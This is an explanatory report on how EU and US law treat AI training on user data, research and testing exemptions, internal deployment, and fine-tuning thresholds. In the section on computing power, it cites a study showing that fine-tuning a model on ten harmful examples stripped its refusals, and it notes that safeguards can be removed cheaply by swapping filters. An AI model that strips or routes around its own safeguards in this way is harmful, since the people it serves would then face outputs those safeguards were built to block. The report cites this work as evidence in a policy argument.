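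The argument for the clause is that developers need to know which legal ground they can use before they spend millions on training. Large models learn from text by so many people that asking each one for consent would be impractical. A small European company is also less able than Google or Meta to afford years of litigation. The EDPB has already accepted that legitimate interest can be a valid ground, so a clause that only confirmed this would change little. The European Commission's original proposal kept an exception for cases where people's own interests prevail and included an unconditional right to object.

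noyb's concern is that the Council has turned a possible ground into a presumption. If it is right, the clause would remove much of the reason to ask what a company is using data for. "In the context of AI" is an even broader phrase than "improving the service", since it could cover a medical model, an advertising system and a warmer chatbot. noyb also expects large American companies to benefit most, because they have collected the most data. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty for developers without going this far, for example by listing particular uses and the safeguards that each requires.

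### "Internal research" in US state law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but many states have consumer privacy laws. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act limits companies to data that are relevant and reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose, and requires consent for sensitive data. But these duties do not restrict a company's ability to conduct "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". Colorado and Connecticut have nearly identical exemptions.

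Training a chatbot on users' conversations easily fits these words, as does running an A/B test. Virginia limits the exemption to uses that are reasonably necessary and proportionate, and the company must prove that its use qualifies. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a user who thinks the training was disproportionate cannot sue under it.

Virginia has a separate exemption for public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest, which requires approval and monitoring by an IRB or a similar independent body. The exemption for internal research has no such condition, so a company may need an ethics committee to claim an exemption for studying its users to benefit the public, but not for studying them to improve its product. A company therefore benefits from calling its work "internal research" under Virginia's privacy law, whereas under the Common Rule it benefits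 from avoiding the word "research".

California's privacy law also distinguishes scientific research from companies' internal research. It defines "research" as work meant to contribute to public or scientific knowledge, and separately lists "internal research for technological development and demonstration" among the business purposes for which companies may use data. The phrase "technological development and demonstration" also appears in the GDPR's recital on scientific research, but the EDPB reads it much more narrowly there.

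A 2025 amendment to Connecticut's privacy law requires covered companies to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. The amendment does not prohibit this training, but "improving our services" is no longer a sufficient description of it.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any state. In February 2024 its staff warned that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and announces the change only through a quiet, retroactive amendment to its terms. The FTC had already brought cases against companies that applied new terms to data people had handed over under the old ones. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics"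 reading programme, for renting out customers' data despite promising not to, and for rewriting its privacy policy. In 2023 it brought one against the genetic-testing company 1Health.io.

This rule protects people only if the company made them a specific promise. A company that has always reserved the right to "improve our services" can start training on old chats without obviously breaking a promise. The FTC could still argue that users would not have understood the phrase to include training, but that is harder to prove than a broken promise. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to write vague terms from the start.

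The FTC has been stricter about children. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely and had not honoured parents' requests to delete them. Amazon kept the recordings partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The FTC rejected this as a justification for keeping children's data indefinitely, and the settlement barred Amazon from building or improving its products with data it should have deleted.

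In 2025 the FTC also revised its rule on the online privacy of children under 13. The agency now considers that giving a child's data to another company to train AI is not integral to a service, so the operator needs separate consent from a parent. The revised rule forbids operators from keeping children's data indefinitely. A company that trains its own model on children's chats still needs a parent's consent to collect the chats and a specific reason to keep them, but it does not need the separate consent for disclosure.

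### A conversation about a divorce

Suppose a user in the EU asks the example company's chatbot for advice on a divorce. The company needs the message to write a reply, but training the warmer version on it is a separate purpose. The company should say that it trains models on conversations to change how the chatbot speaks, because "improving the service" does not describe that purpose well enough.

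The company could claim a legitimate interest in building a chatbot that people like, but the necessity test would be difficult to pass. Developers can fine-tune a model with as few as 1,000 good examples, so the company could probably find enough volunteers or pay people to write the conversations. The third test takes the user's expectations into account, and the user might expect engineers to investigate a fault but not to use an account of a failing marriage to make the chatbot friendlier. The conversation is also about the user's spouse, who never saw the settings and cannot change them. If it mentions depression or an affair, it probably contains data about health or sex life, and legitimate interest alone is not enough to justify using either.

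Part of the two-week comparison is easier to defend. The company can count return visits without reading any conversations, and users of an online service can reasonably expect some such measurement. But the search for signs of distress involves health data, so it would probably need users' explicit consent.

For a user in Virginia, the exemption for internal research would probably cover the training and both measurements if they were proportionate. The company would risk FTC action if it had promised the user at sign-up never to train on chats. It could change that promise for future conversations if it told users clearly, but it would need the user's agreement before training on the old ones.

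A user who has switched training off might click thumbs-down on an answer about their divorce because its cheerful tone upset them. Under terms like those of ChatGPT and Grok, that click would let the company train on the whole conversation. The company could instead record the rating and ask whether it may also keep the conversation.

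## "Research" and "testing" in the EU AI Act

Most duties under the EU AI Act, unlike those under the GDPR, begin only when a company releases a system or starts using it. Article 2 also has two exclusions for research. Under Article 2(6), the Act does not cover a system or model if science is the "sole purpose" for which someone built it and put it into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service.

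Article 2(6) depends on what the system is for. A university that builds and uses a model only for its own experiments can run it for years without the Act applying. Article 2(8) depends on timing, not the developer's motive. Recital 25 confirms that Article 2(8) covers a company training its next commercial chatbot as well as a university testing a theory.

| | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) |
|---|---|---|
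| What it excludes | A system or model, and its output | Work on a system or model |
| Main condition | Scientific research is the only purpose of both building and using it | Nobody has released it or put it into service |
| Effect of a commercial purpose | Rules out the exclusion | None |
| Live testing on people | Not mentioned | Not excluded |

Neither exclusion affects other laws. A company that relies on Article 2(8) while training a model on users' chats still needs a legal ground under the GDPR.

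The research label can have a greater effect under the AI Act than under the GDPR, because the AI Act doesn't apply at all to systems that qualify under Article 2(6). Yet the Act doesn't define scientific research, and the definition that EU lawmakers are negotiating would be part of the GDPR.

### Testing in real-world conditions

Article 2(8) doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

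The boundary between laboratory work and real-world testing is not always clear. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) discusses a diagnostic system that analyses live data in a hospital without showing anyone its conclusions. Developers who want to know whether its diagnoses are right may be testing it for its intended purpose, but if they only want to know whether it works with the hospital's computers, they are probably still developing it.

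For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the Act offers a special procedure. The EU AI Act's *Recital 141* explains that this should speed up development while protecting the people involved. A developer that follows the procedure can try the system on real people without the test counting as a release, so it doesn't have to meet most of the high-risk requirements first. The main conditions are in the EU AI Act's *Article 60*:

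1. The developer writes a plan setting out the test's aims, methods, location, participants and duration, and sends it to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale.
2. The authority approves the plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer can treat this as approval, unless national law requires an explicit decision.
3. The developer registers the test, usually in an EU database.
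4. The people taking part give informed consent.
5. Qualified staff oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
6. The test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The developer can extend it by another six if it first notifies the authority and explains why.

*Article 61* of the EU AI Act (2024) requires the developer to tell participants the test's nature, aims and expected length, and any inconvenience it may cause them. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the developer to delete their data. As an exception, police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm participants, and police must delete their data afterwards.

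The authority can inspect a test without warning. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must report it and either reduce the danger immediately or stop the test until it has done so. The developer is also liable under ordinary law for any damage the test causes.

This procedure is similar to IRB review, but it is triggered by the system's risk category rather than the developer's aim of producing generalizable knowledge. A product regulator conducts the review, although Article 60 leaves in place any ethics review that other laws require. The procedure is stricter than the Common Rule in one respect, because a market surveillance authority, unlike an IRB, cannot waive consent.

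The condition about reversing decisions is easier to meet for some systems than for others. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom the software rejected, but nobody can undo a conversation that has upset someone.

### The gap for ordinary chatbots

Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose chatbot is not normally one. A company that wants to test such a chatbot on the public before release could apply to join a regulatory sandbox, a testing programme supervised by an authority. The Act has no procedure for doing this outside a sandbox.

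One interpretation is that a live test outside a sandbox counts as a release. Article 2(8) covers only work before release, and a company that supplies a new chatbot to its customers has probably released it, whatever the test is for. The company would therefore gain little by arguing that its A/B test isn't "testing in real-world conditions" as the Act defines it because the test is meant to find out which version people prefer, not whether the chatbot meets the Act's requirements.

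The Act therefore applies to the live test, but requires little of the company. The company must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. It must also avoid the practices that the Act bans, which include some kinds of harmful manipulation. If it built the underlying model, it may have separate duties as the maker of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act does not require a test plan, approval, a time limit or participants' consent.

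A company that wants to use Article 60 to test recruitment software on 50 applicants needs a regulator's approval and the consent of all 50. A company that tests a new chatbot personality on 100,000 people needs neither under the AI Act. There is a case for this difference, since recruitment software can keep someone from getting a job and most changes to a chatbot are harmless. But the risk category depends on what the product is for, so a chatbot stays in the same category whether the company changes its font or gives it a personality that might make users emotionally dependent.

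### Mixed purposes

Article 2(6) applies only if a system is both built and used solely for scientific research. Many projects have two purposes from the beginning or acquire a second one later.

| Case | Does Article 2(6) apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A university builds a model for its own experiments | Yes | Research is the only purpose |
| A university uses a commercial chatbot in a study | Not to the chatbot | The company built it for other purposes |
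| A university later sells its research model | Not after the sale | The model now has a commercial use |
| A company builds a model for one experiment and publishes the results | Probably | Neither the text nor Recital 25 excludes companies |
| A company publishes a paper about a model it also sells | No | The model has two purposes |
| A hospital restricts an old screening tool to research | Unclear | Its developers originally built it for patient care |

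Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a research model that turns out to have commercial value loses its exclusion from the Act retroactively, or may never be used outside research. The Act doesn't specify. The most sensible reading is that it applies from the sale onwards, because if the exclusion were lost retroactively, a university could have broken the law years before anyone thought of selling the model.

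If the university planned to sell the model from the start, research was never the model's sole purpose, but Article 2(8) would still have excluded the development work from the Act. The university would be subject to the Act only if it had already put the model to use, for example by letting its hospital rely on the predictions.

Publication doesn't settle whether a company laboratory's research qualifies for the exemption in Article 2(6). The laboratory may train a model only to answer a scientific question, but the company will usually hope that the answer improves its products. Hardly any company research would qualify if every such hope counted as a second purpose, but a great deal would if only a plan to sell that particular model counted. The second reading fits the text better, since Article 2(6) is about the purpose of the system rather than how people eventually use what they learn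 from it.

### Too loose or too strict

Critics of the exclusions worry about regulatory arbitrage, in which a company arranges or describes its work so that a weaker rule applies. Meszaros and colleagues describe hypothetical cases in which a company runs a system outside the EU, feeds live data into what it calls a simulation, splits a model between several systems, or collects data silently on site. Running the system abroad might not avoid the Act, which also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output. A simulation that uses live data would be harder for a regulator to challenge, because the Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" but doesn't define "real-world conditions" on its own.

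Conversely, a strict reading of "sole purpose" could burden genuine research. Public funders often expect scientists to share findings with industry, and some fund only projects that have a commercial partner. Meszaros and colleagues warn that the wording could hinder these partnerships or add compliance work. It could also affect non-profit projects in areas such as disease prediction or disaster response, which researchers may design from the start for public institutions to use.

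A looser reading of "sole" would help both the university with an industrial partner and the company that wants to avoid the Act. The paper also favours greater transparency about research with private partners, which would better separate the two cases. A regulator that could see the funding agreement and the plans for the model could distinguish a scientific project from product development more easily than by interpreting the word "sole".

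Another weakness of Article 2(6) is that, unlike Article 2(8), it doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions from its exemption. A team that builds a system solely for a study can apparently try it on the public without following Article 60. If researchers in the EU repeated the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment today, they could argue that they had built their software only for science and so had no duty under the Act to tell people that they were dealing with an AI. Recital 25 calls for research to follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but recitals aren't binding.

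### Models used only inside the company

Companies sometimes use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Unlike California's SB 53, the AI Act doesn't expressly mention internal use. In a memorandum, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examines the arguments for and against the Act covering it.

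The most direct argument that the Act covers internal systems is its definition of putting into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives an internal system to its staff in Paris seems to do that. The Act also applies to deployers in the EU, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, with no exception for those that built the system themselves. It could even apply to a developer that runs the system only in California, if its European staff use the output.

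Pistillo considers the argument that internal use also counts as placing a system on the market, because the Act's definition covers supply for "use" in the course of a commercial activity. He doubts it because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

The main argument against applying the Act to internal use is that the Act treats models and systems differently. A system can come under the Act when its developer puts it into service, but the duties for a general-purpose model begin when the developer places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On this view, a company can use its most capable model internally without taking on any of the duties for general-purpose models.

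Pistillo replies that a model is of limited use until its developer connects it to software, data and tools, which makes it part of a system. Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

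Recital 97 also contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This would exempt a model that summarises staff meetings, but perhaps not one that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot. The exception supports Pistillo's broader argument, because it would be unnecessary if internal use could never trigger the duties.

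The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also support covering internal use. According to Pistillo, they list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. The guidelines show how the Commission reads the Act, though a court could disagree. The case for covering internal systems is good, but the case for covering the models inside them is weaker because it relies on a recital to extend the words of an article.

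The dispute matters most for models that a company never releases. Once the Act covers a general-purpose model with systemic risk (one that could cause large-scale harm), its developer must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, including during development. A company that keeps its model internal might never have to do this.

### When AI does the research

A company can also use an AI system to design, train or test the next one. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. But Article 2(6) exempts the system from the Act if this work counts as "scientific research" and the company built the system only for that purpose.

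Pistillo argues that the exclusion is much narrower, because Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research. Product-oriented research is excluded only until someone puts the resulting system into service, and a system already in use inside a company has passed that point.

One proposal for separating scientific research from product-oriented research borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as experiments or analysis carried out under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes work such as scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. AI research could similarly be classified by its scale and purpose.

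Under these tests, researchers are doing science when they deliberately train a flawed model to see whether safety training removes the flaw, or when they study a model's internals to understand its computations. Pistillo also gives the example of a model that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. Making chips run more efficiently or correcting weaknesses in current AI systems would be product-oriented.

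The test of scale works poorly for AI. Pistillo himself points out that the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and that about 3,000 authors signed one of its most important papers. Computing power also has no obvious equivalent of a tonne. Requiring controlled conditions is more useful because it draws attention to whether the work endangers anyone.

Purpose is also hard to judge. A new training method may begin as a published discovery and become the basis of a company's next product. Even a study of deliberately flawed models can lead to better training for commercial ones. REACH is also only an analogy, and a company could instead cite the GDPR's broad recital on scientific research to argue for a much wider exclusion.

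Whether a system qualifies for the Act's research exclusion may depend more often on the word "sole" than on the word "scientific". A general AI research assistant that helps with safety experiments and also speeds up product training doesn't qualify on any reading. To use the exclusion, a company would need to build a separate system for science and keep it away from product work. A regulator could check this from records of what the system did, which are better evidence than the name of the team that ran it.

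### The 2026 amendments

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), became law separately from the proposed changes to the GDPR and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It left Articles 2(6) and 61 unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows no change to the exclusion in Article 2(8) either. The disputes over "sole purpose" and internal use therefore remain open.

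The regulation widened the testing procedure. Article 60 used to cover only a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, but now also covers high-risk AI in some products with their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. A new Article 60a lets national governments permit similar tests for another group of products, such as machinery. The new testing rules start on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

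The omnibus also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system released before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

This currently gives companies an unusual reason to avoid the word "testing". A company that launches recruitment software in 2026 can benefit from the delay. If it chose the more cautious option and ran a test under Article 60, it wouldn't get the same benefit, because the test doesn't count as a release. It would also have to write a plan, get approval and ask for consent.

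The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect records, question staff and order a company to explain its system. For many large chatbots, the AI Office will therefore decide whether a supposed test was really a release.

### The example company's position

Article 2(8) excludes the example company's in-house training and fine-tuning of the warmer version from the Act. It also excludes the contractors' attempts to provoke bad answers, provided they use a separate test version. If the underlying model is already on the market, the company's existing duties for that model continue.

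The two-week comparison is different, because the company supplies the warmer version to the public as part of its business. Calling the comparison a test would not bring it under Article 2(8), nor would calling it a study bring it under Article 2(6), since the company intends to offer the winning version to everyone. But whatever the comparison is called, the AI Act doesn't require the company to ask the 200,000 users for consent.

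The company could face stricter rules if it looks for signs of distress in users' voices. The Act lists emotion recognition from biometric data, which can include a voice, among its high-risk uses. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, a company that wants to test such a detector on the public before release will need an approved plan and informed consent. It will need neither if it looks for the same emotions in typed messages. Advertising the warmer version as a treatment for depression could also make it a medical device, and possibly a high-risk system.

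Suppose the company also has a stronger, unreleased model, which its Dublin staff use to write practice conversations for training the warmer version. On Pistillo's reading, the Act covers this internal system. If the company could not have built its product without those conversations, it would have a weak argument that the work is purely internal.

The company could rely on the research exclusion in Article 2(6) if it built a separate chatbot only to study how warmth affects people and never offered it as a product. The AI Act would not apply even to a live trial with the public, although the GDPR still would. If the company later decided to sell the chatbot, it would lose the exclusion.

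## When fine-tuning makes a new product

A safety check covers a product as it was when it was checked. If a company could pass with one version and then sell a very different one, the check would not protect people who use the new version. But if every change required a new check, companies would put off fixing faults, and software makers, who change their products constantly, would spend much of their time on paperwork. Lawmakers therefore need a rule for how large a change must be before the legal duties start again. When someone other than the original maker changes the product, the rule also determines who has those duties.

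EU law had a test for when a changed product counts as new before it had rules on AI. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the test to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. Under the guide, a product counts as new if a change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee, the change creates a different hazard or a greater risk, and someone then supplies the product or puts it to use. The maker doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

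### One third of the original computing power

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Recital 97, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the company that fine-tuned it becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

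Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^23 operations fine-tuning a model that took 6 × 10^25 to train:

(3 × 10^23) ÷ (6 × 10^25) = 0.005, or 0.5%

The threshold is 2 × 10^25 operations, about 67 times what the company used, so the company is not the model's provider. It still has any duties that come with the chatbot it builds on the model. If it had trained a language model from scratch with the same 3 × 10^23 operations, it would normally have been a provider, because the Commission generally treats language models trained with more than 10^23 operations as general-purpose. That model would almost certainly be much weaker than the fine-tuned one.

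If a modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the substitute threshold is one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

The company in the example stays below the threshold either way, but the substitute can change the result for a smaller model. If the original model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, a modifier who knows this can use about 1.7 × 10^24 before becoming a provider. A modifier who can't find out can use only about 3.3 × 10^22. If two companies each used 3 × 10^23 operations to modify that model in the same way, only the one that couldn't find the original figure would become a provider.

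The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the start of the first large training run, including work after release, as part of the same model's life. The developer must keep its documents up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. If the example company built its own model, the warmer version is still the same model, however much computing power the change took.

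The guidelines also specify which computing power a developer must count towards the 10^25 threshold. They exclude evaluation and red-teaming, because these don't improve the model, but include generating private training text, even text the developer throws away. A company that generates 100 practice conversations and trains on the best ten must count the computing power for all 100. Calling the work red-teaming wouldn't change this, since the exclusion covers only work that doesn't improve the model.

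The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

### Substantial modification

For high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, the test is whether a change is a "substantial modification", regardless of the computing power used. The *EU AI Act* (2024) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

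Such a system needs a new assessment even if only its current user will keep using it (European Commission, *Article 43*). The July 2026 amendments to Article 43 concern AI in products with their own safety laws (Council of the European Union, 2026).

Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then considers several changes to it:

| Change | Does it involve training a model? | Substantial modification? |
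|---|---|---|
| Also assessing staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Possibly | Probably, if the first assessment did not cover it |
| Using it for every job the retailer advertises | No | Unclear |
| Retraining it on the past year's applications | Yes | Unclear |
| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off | No | Unclear |
| Accepting the vendor's newer underlying model | Not by the retailer | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

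Lowering the cut-off requires no training, but it could affect more applicants than a year of retraining. The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, and Schnurr reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was still preparing them.

The retailer could become the provider. Under Article 25, an outsider takes over the provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A company can change a system's purpose without modifying the model. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company that licenses a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system by writing a standard prompt. The prompt gives the chatbot a job description and a batch of CVs and asks for a ranked shortlist. It is less clear whether the same applies when human resources staff rank the candidates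 themselves but ask the chatbot to summarise the CVs.

The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, shows that the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

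The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's update *EU AI Act News* (2026). The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents count as evidence of the system's purpose, so a disclaimer in the terms would be less convincing if the advertisements showed a manager using it to choose whom to hire.

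### Agreeing changes in advance

A company can avoid some disputes about later changes by describing them before the regulator first reviews the product. The FDA allows this for medical AI through "predetermined change control plans", which Congress authorised in December 2022. The maker lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company could retrain software that detects strokes on brain scans to work with new scanners, provided the software still met an agreed level of accuracy. The plan could not cover retraining it to detect tumours, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

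The AI Act has a similar rule. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications. The main difference is that for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it can write a broad plan and approve it. Schnurr describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for providers. The FDA's method is slower, but a reviewer with no stake in the product can stop the company from defining "planned" to suit itself.

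Even a well-checked plan can miss effects on other systems. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk from surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor retrains it under an agreed plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives estimates unlike those its makers tested it on, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

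### California's two definitions of training

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations also counts reinforcement learning, in which a developer adjusts a model by scoring its answers. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on initial training and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning:

(9 × 10^25) + (2 × 10^25) = 1.1 × 10^26

The model is now 10% above the threshold. Calling the second stage "post-training" or dividing it into ten small updates wouldn't change that, because the law counts any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The developer could stay under the threshold by keeping the later work below 10^25. If it plans to use the full amount from the start, it is a frontier developer as soon as training begins, because the definition covers computing power that a developer "intends to use".

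The result is different under the EU's AI Act. The model passed the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations during initial training, and the reinforcement learning is a later stage in the same model's lifecycle.

SB 53 does not cover the fine-tuning company from the first sum, because its model's total is 6.03 × 10^25. Even if the company had started from a model above 10^26, it would probably not be a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power that the person in question has used or intends to use.

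According to the law firm Goodwin, SB 53 requires a transparency report from a developer above the threshold when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. SB 53's definitions don't include "substantially modified". Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to qualify. They can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for not following their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to define the term narrowly.

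AB 2013, another California law, makes the choice of word much less important. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and it defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning. If the example company used people's chats only to test the warmer version, it could truthfully tell users that it hadn't trained on their chats, in the engineers' sense, but it would still have to include them in its AB 2013 summary. The Commission's guidelines, by contrast, leave evaluation out of a model's training compute. The difference makes sense because the guidelines use training compute to estimate a model's capabilities, while AB 2013 is about where developers get their data.

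Under AB 2013, the developer must publish this documentation again before releasing an update, including a fine-tuned version, that materially changes the system's functionality or performance. An update that makes a chatbot noticeably warmer would probably qualify. But the law requires only disclosure, and doesn't give users the right to keep their chats out of the training data.

### What computing power misses

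The one-third rule is even harder to reach by fine-tuning than it looks. For many language models, according to the Commission's guidelines, the computing power used in training is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words it trains on. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves P unchanged, so the ratio of the modifier's computing power to the first developer's equals the ratio of their token counts. If the first developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would need to train on 5 trillion to reach one third. A thousand conversations of 1,000 tokens each total one million tokens, or one fifteen-millionth of the original number.

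Yet a small amount of data can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with many harmful requests it would have refused before. A company can also weaken a system's safeguards without training, by replacing the filters that screen its input and output. Schnurr says such changes may alter a high-risk system's risks.

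The Commission accepts that computing power is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but argues that developers, many of them small, need a test they can apply easily. They can estimate computing power before they start, whereas they may not know until afterwards whether a model has become more dangerous, and experts may disagree even then. Similarly, when California's technology department recommends changes to SB 53's definitions each year, it must consider how easily developers can tell whether they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this.

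A high threshold also spares thousands of people who adapt models for harmless purposes, such as answering questions about a company's products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, their duties as model providers generally cover only the modification, although those who modify a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission and manage that risk.

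A model modified below the threshold still has a responsible provider. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee smaller ones, and it is now well known that safeguards can be removed cheaply. That reasoning works for a company that controls fine-tuning through its own service and can refuse harmful training data, but it works less well for a model that anyone can download, because the provider can't undo what others do to their copies.

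A fixed threshold of computing power is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must keep records about a model, but a poor way to find dangerous modifications. The guidelines leave some room for a better test, because the one-third threshold is only an indicative criterion for whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. The Commission could add a second criterion for modifiers who deliberately remove safeguards from a model with systemic risk, however much computing power they use. Most people who adapt models would know immediately that it didn't apply to them.

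### Liability for updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive concerns who pays when a product has hurt someone. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health.

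Anyone other than the original manufacturer who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it is liable as its manufacturer. The original manufacturer remains liable for defects in updates it controls and for failing to provide updates needed for safety. So if the warmer chatbot is defective, the example company can't escape liability by arguing that the original version was safe when people first signed up.

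Whether the warmer version counts as a substantial modification still affects which directive applies. The old directive, from 1985, continues to apply to products released on or before 9 December 2026, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. A substantially modified product counts as newly released when the change is made. If the company launched its chatbot in 2025 and makes it warmer in 2027, a user harmed by the change could have a much stronger claim under the new directive if the modification is substantial. The usual ten-year limit on claims would also start again.

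The directive uses the threshold in product-safety law if there is one. The AI Act's threshold is designed for high-risk systems, so an ordinary chatbot would probably fall under the directive's own test. That test, like the Blue Guide's, depends on whether the manufacturer foresaw the change and whether the change affected the hazard or increased the risk, not on computing power.

If the company's two-week comparison found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 140 people using the warmer version and 70 in the other group, a claimant could cite the figures as evidence of risk and argue that the modification was substantial and the product defective. The company might reply that it had foreseen changes in the product's personality in its first risk assessment. That could defeat the argument that the warmer version was a new product, but it would also show that the company knew such a change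 might be dangerous.

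## "Deployment", "evaluation" and "preview" in frontier AI rules

Under California's SB 53, a company that changes a frontier model enough to make it a new one must publish a transparency report before or when it "deploys" the model, so it does not have to tell the public as soon as it makes the change. In the law's text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy it, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

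### What the exception postpones

The exception most clearly covers outside experts who test a model before release. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on site in a secure environment to evaluate its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring. Giving them a frontier model for this purpose does not count as deployment under California law.

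A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must summarise in its transparency report its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Without the exception, giving an evaluator access to the model would count as deployment, and the report would be due before the evaluator had found anything.

Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report, but it covers only basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on its use.

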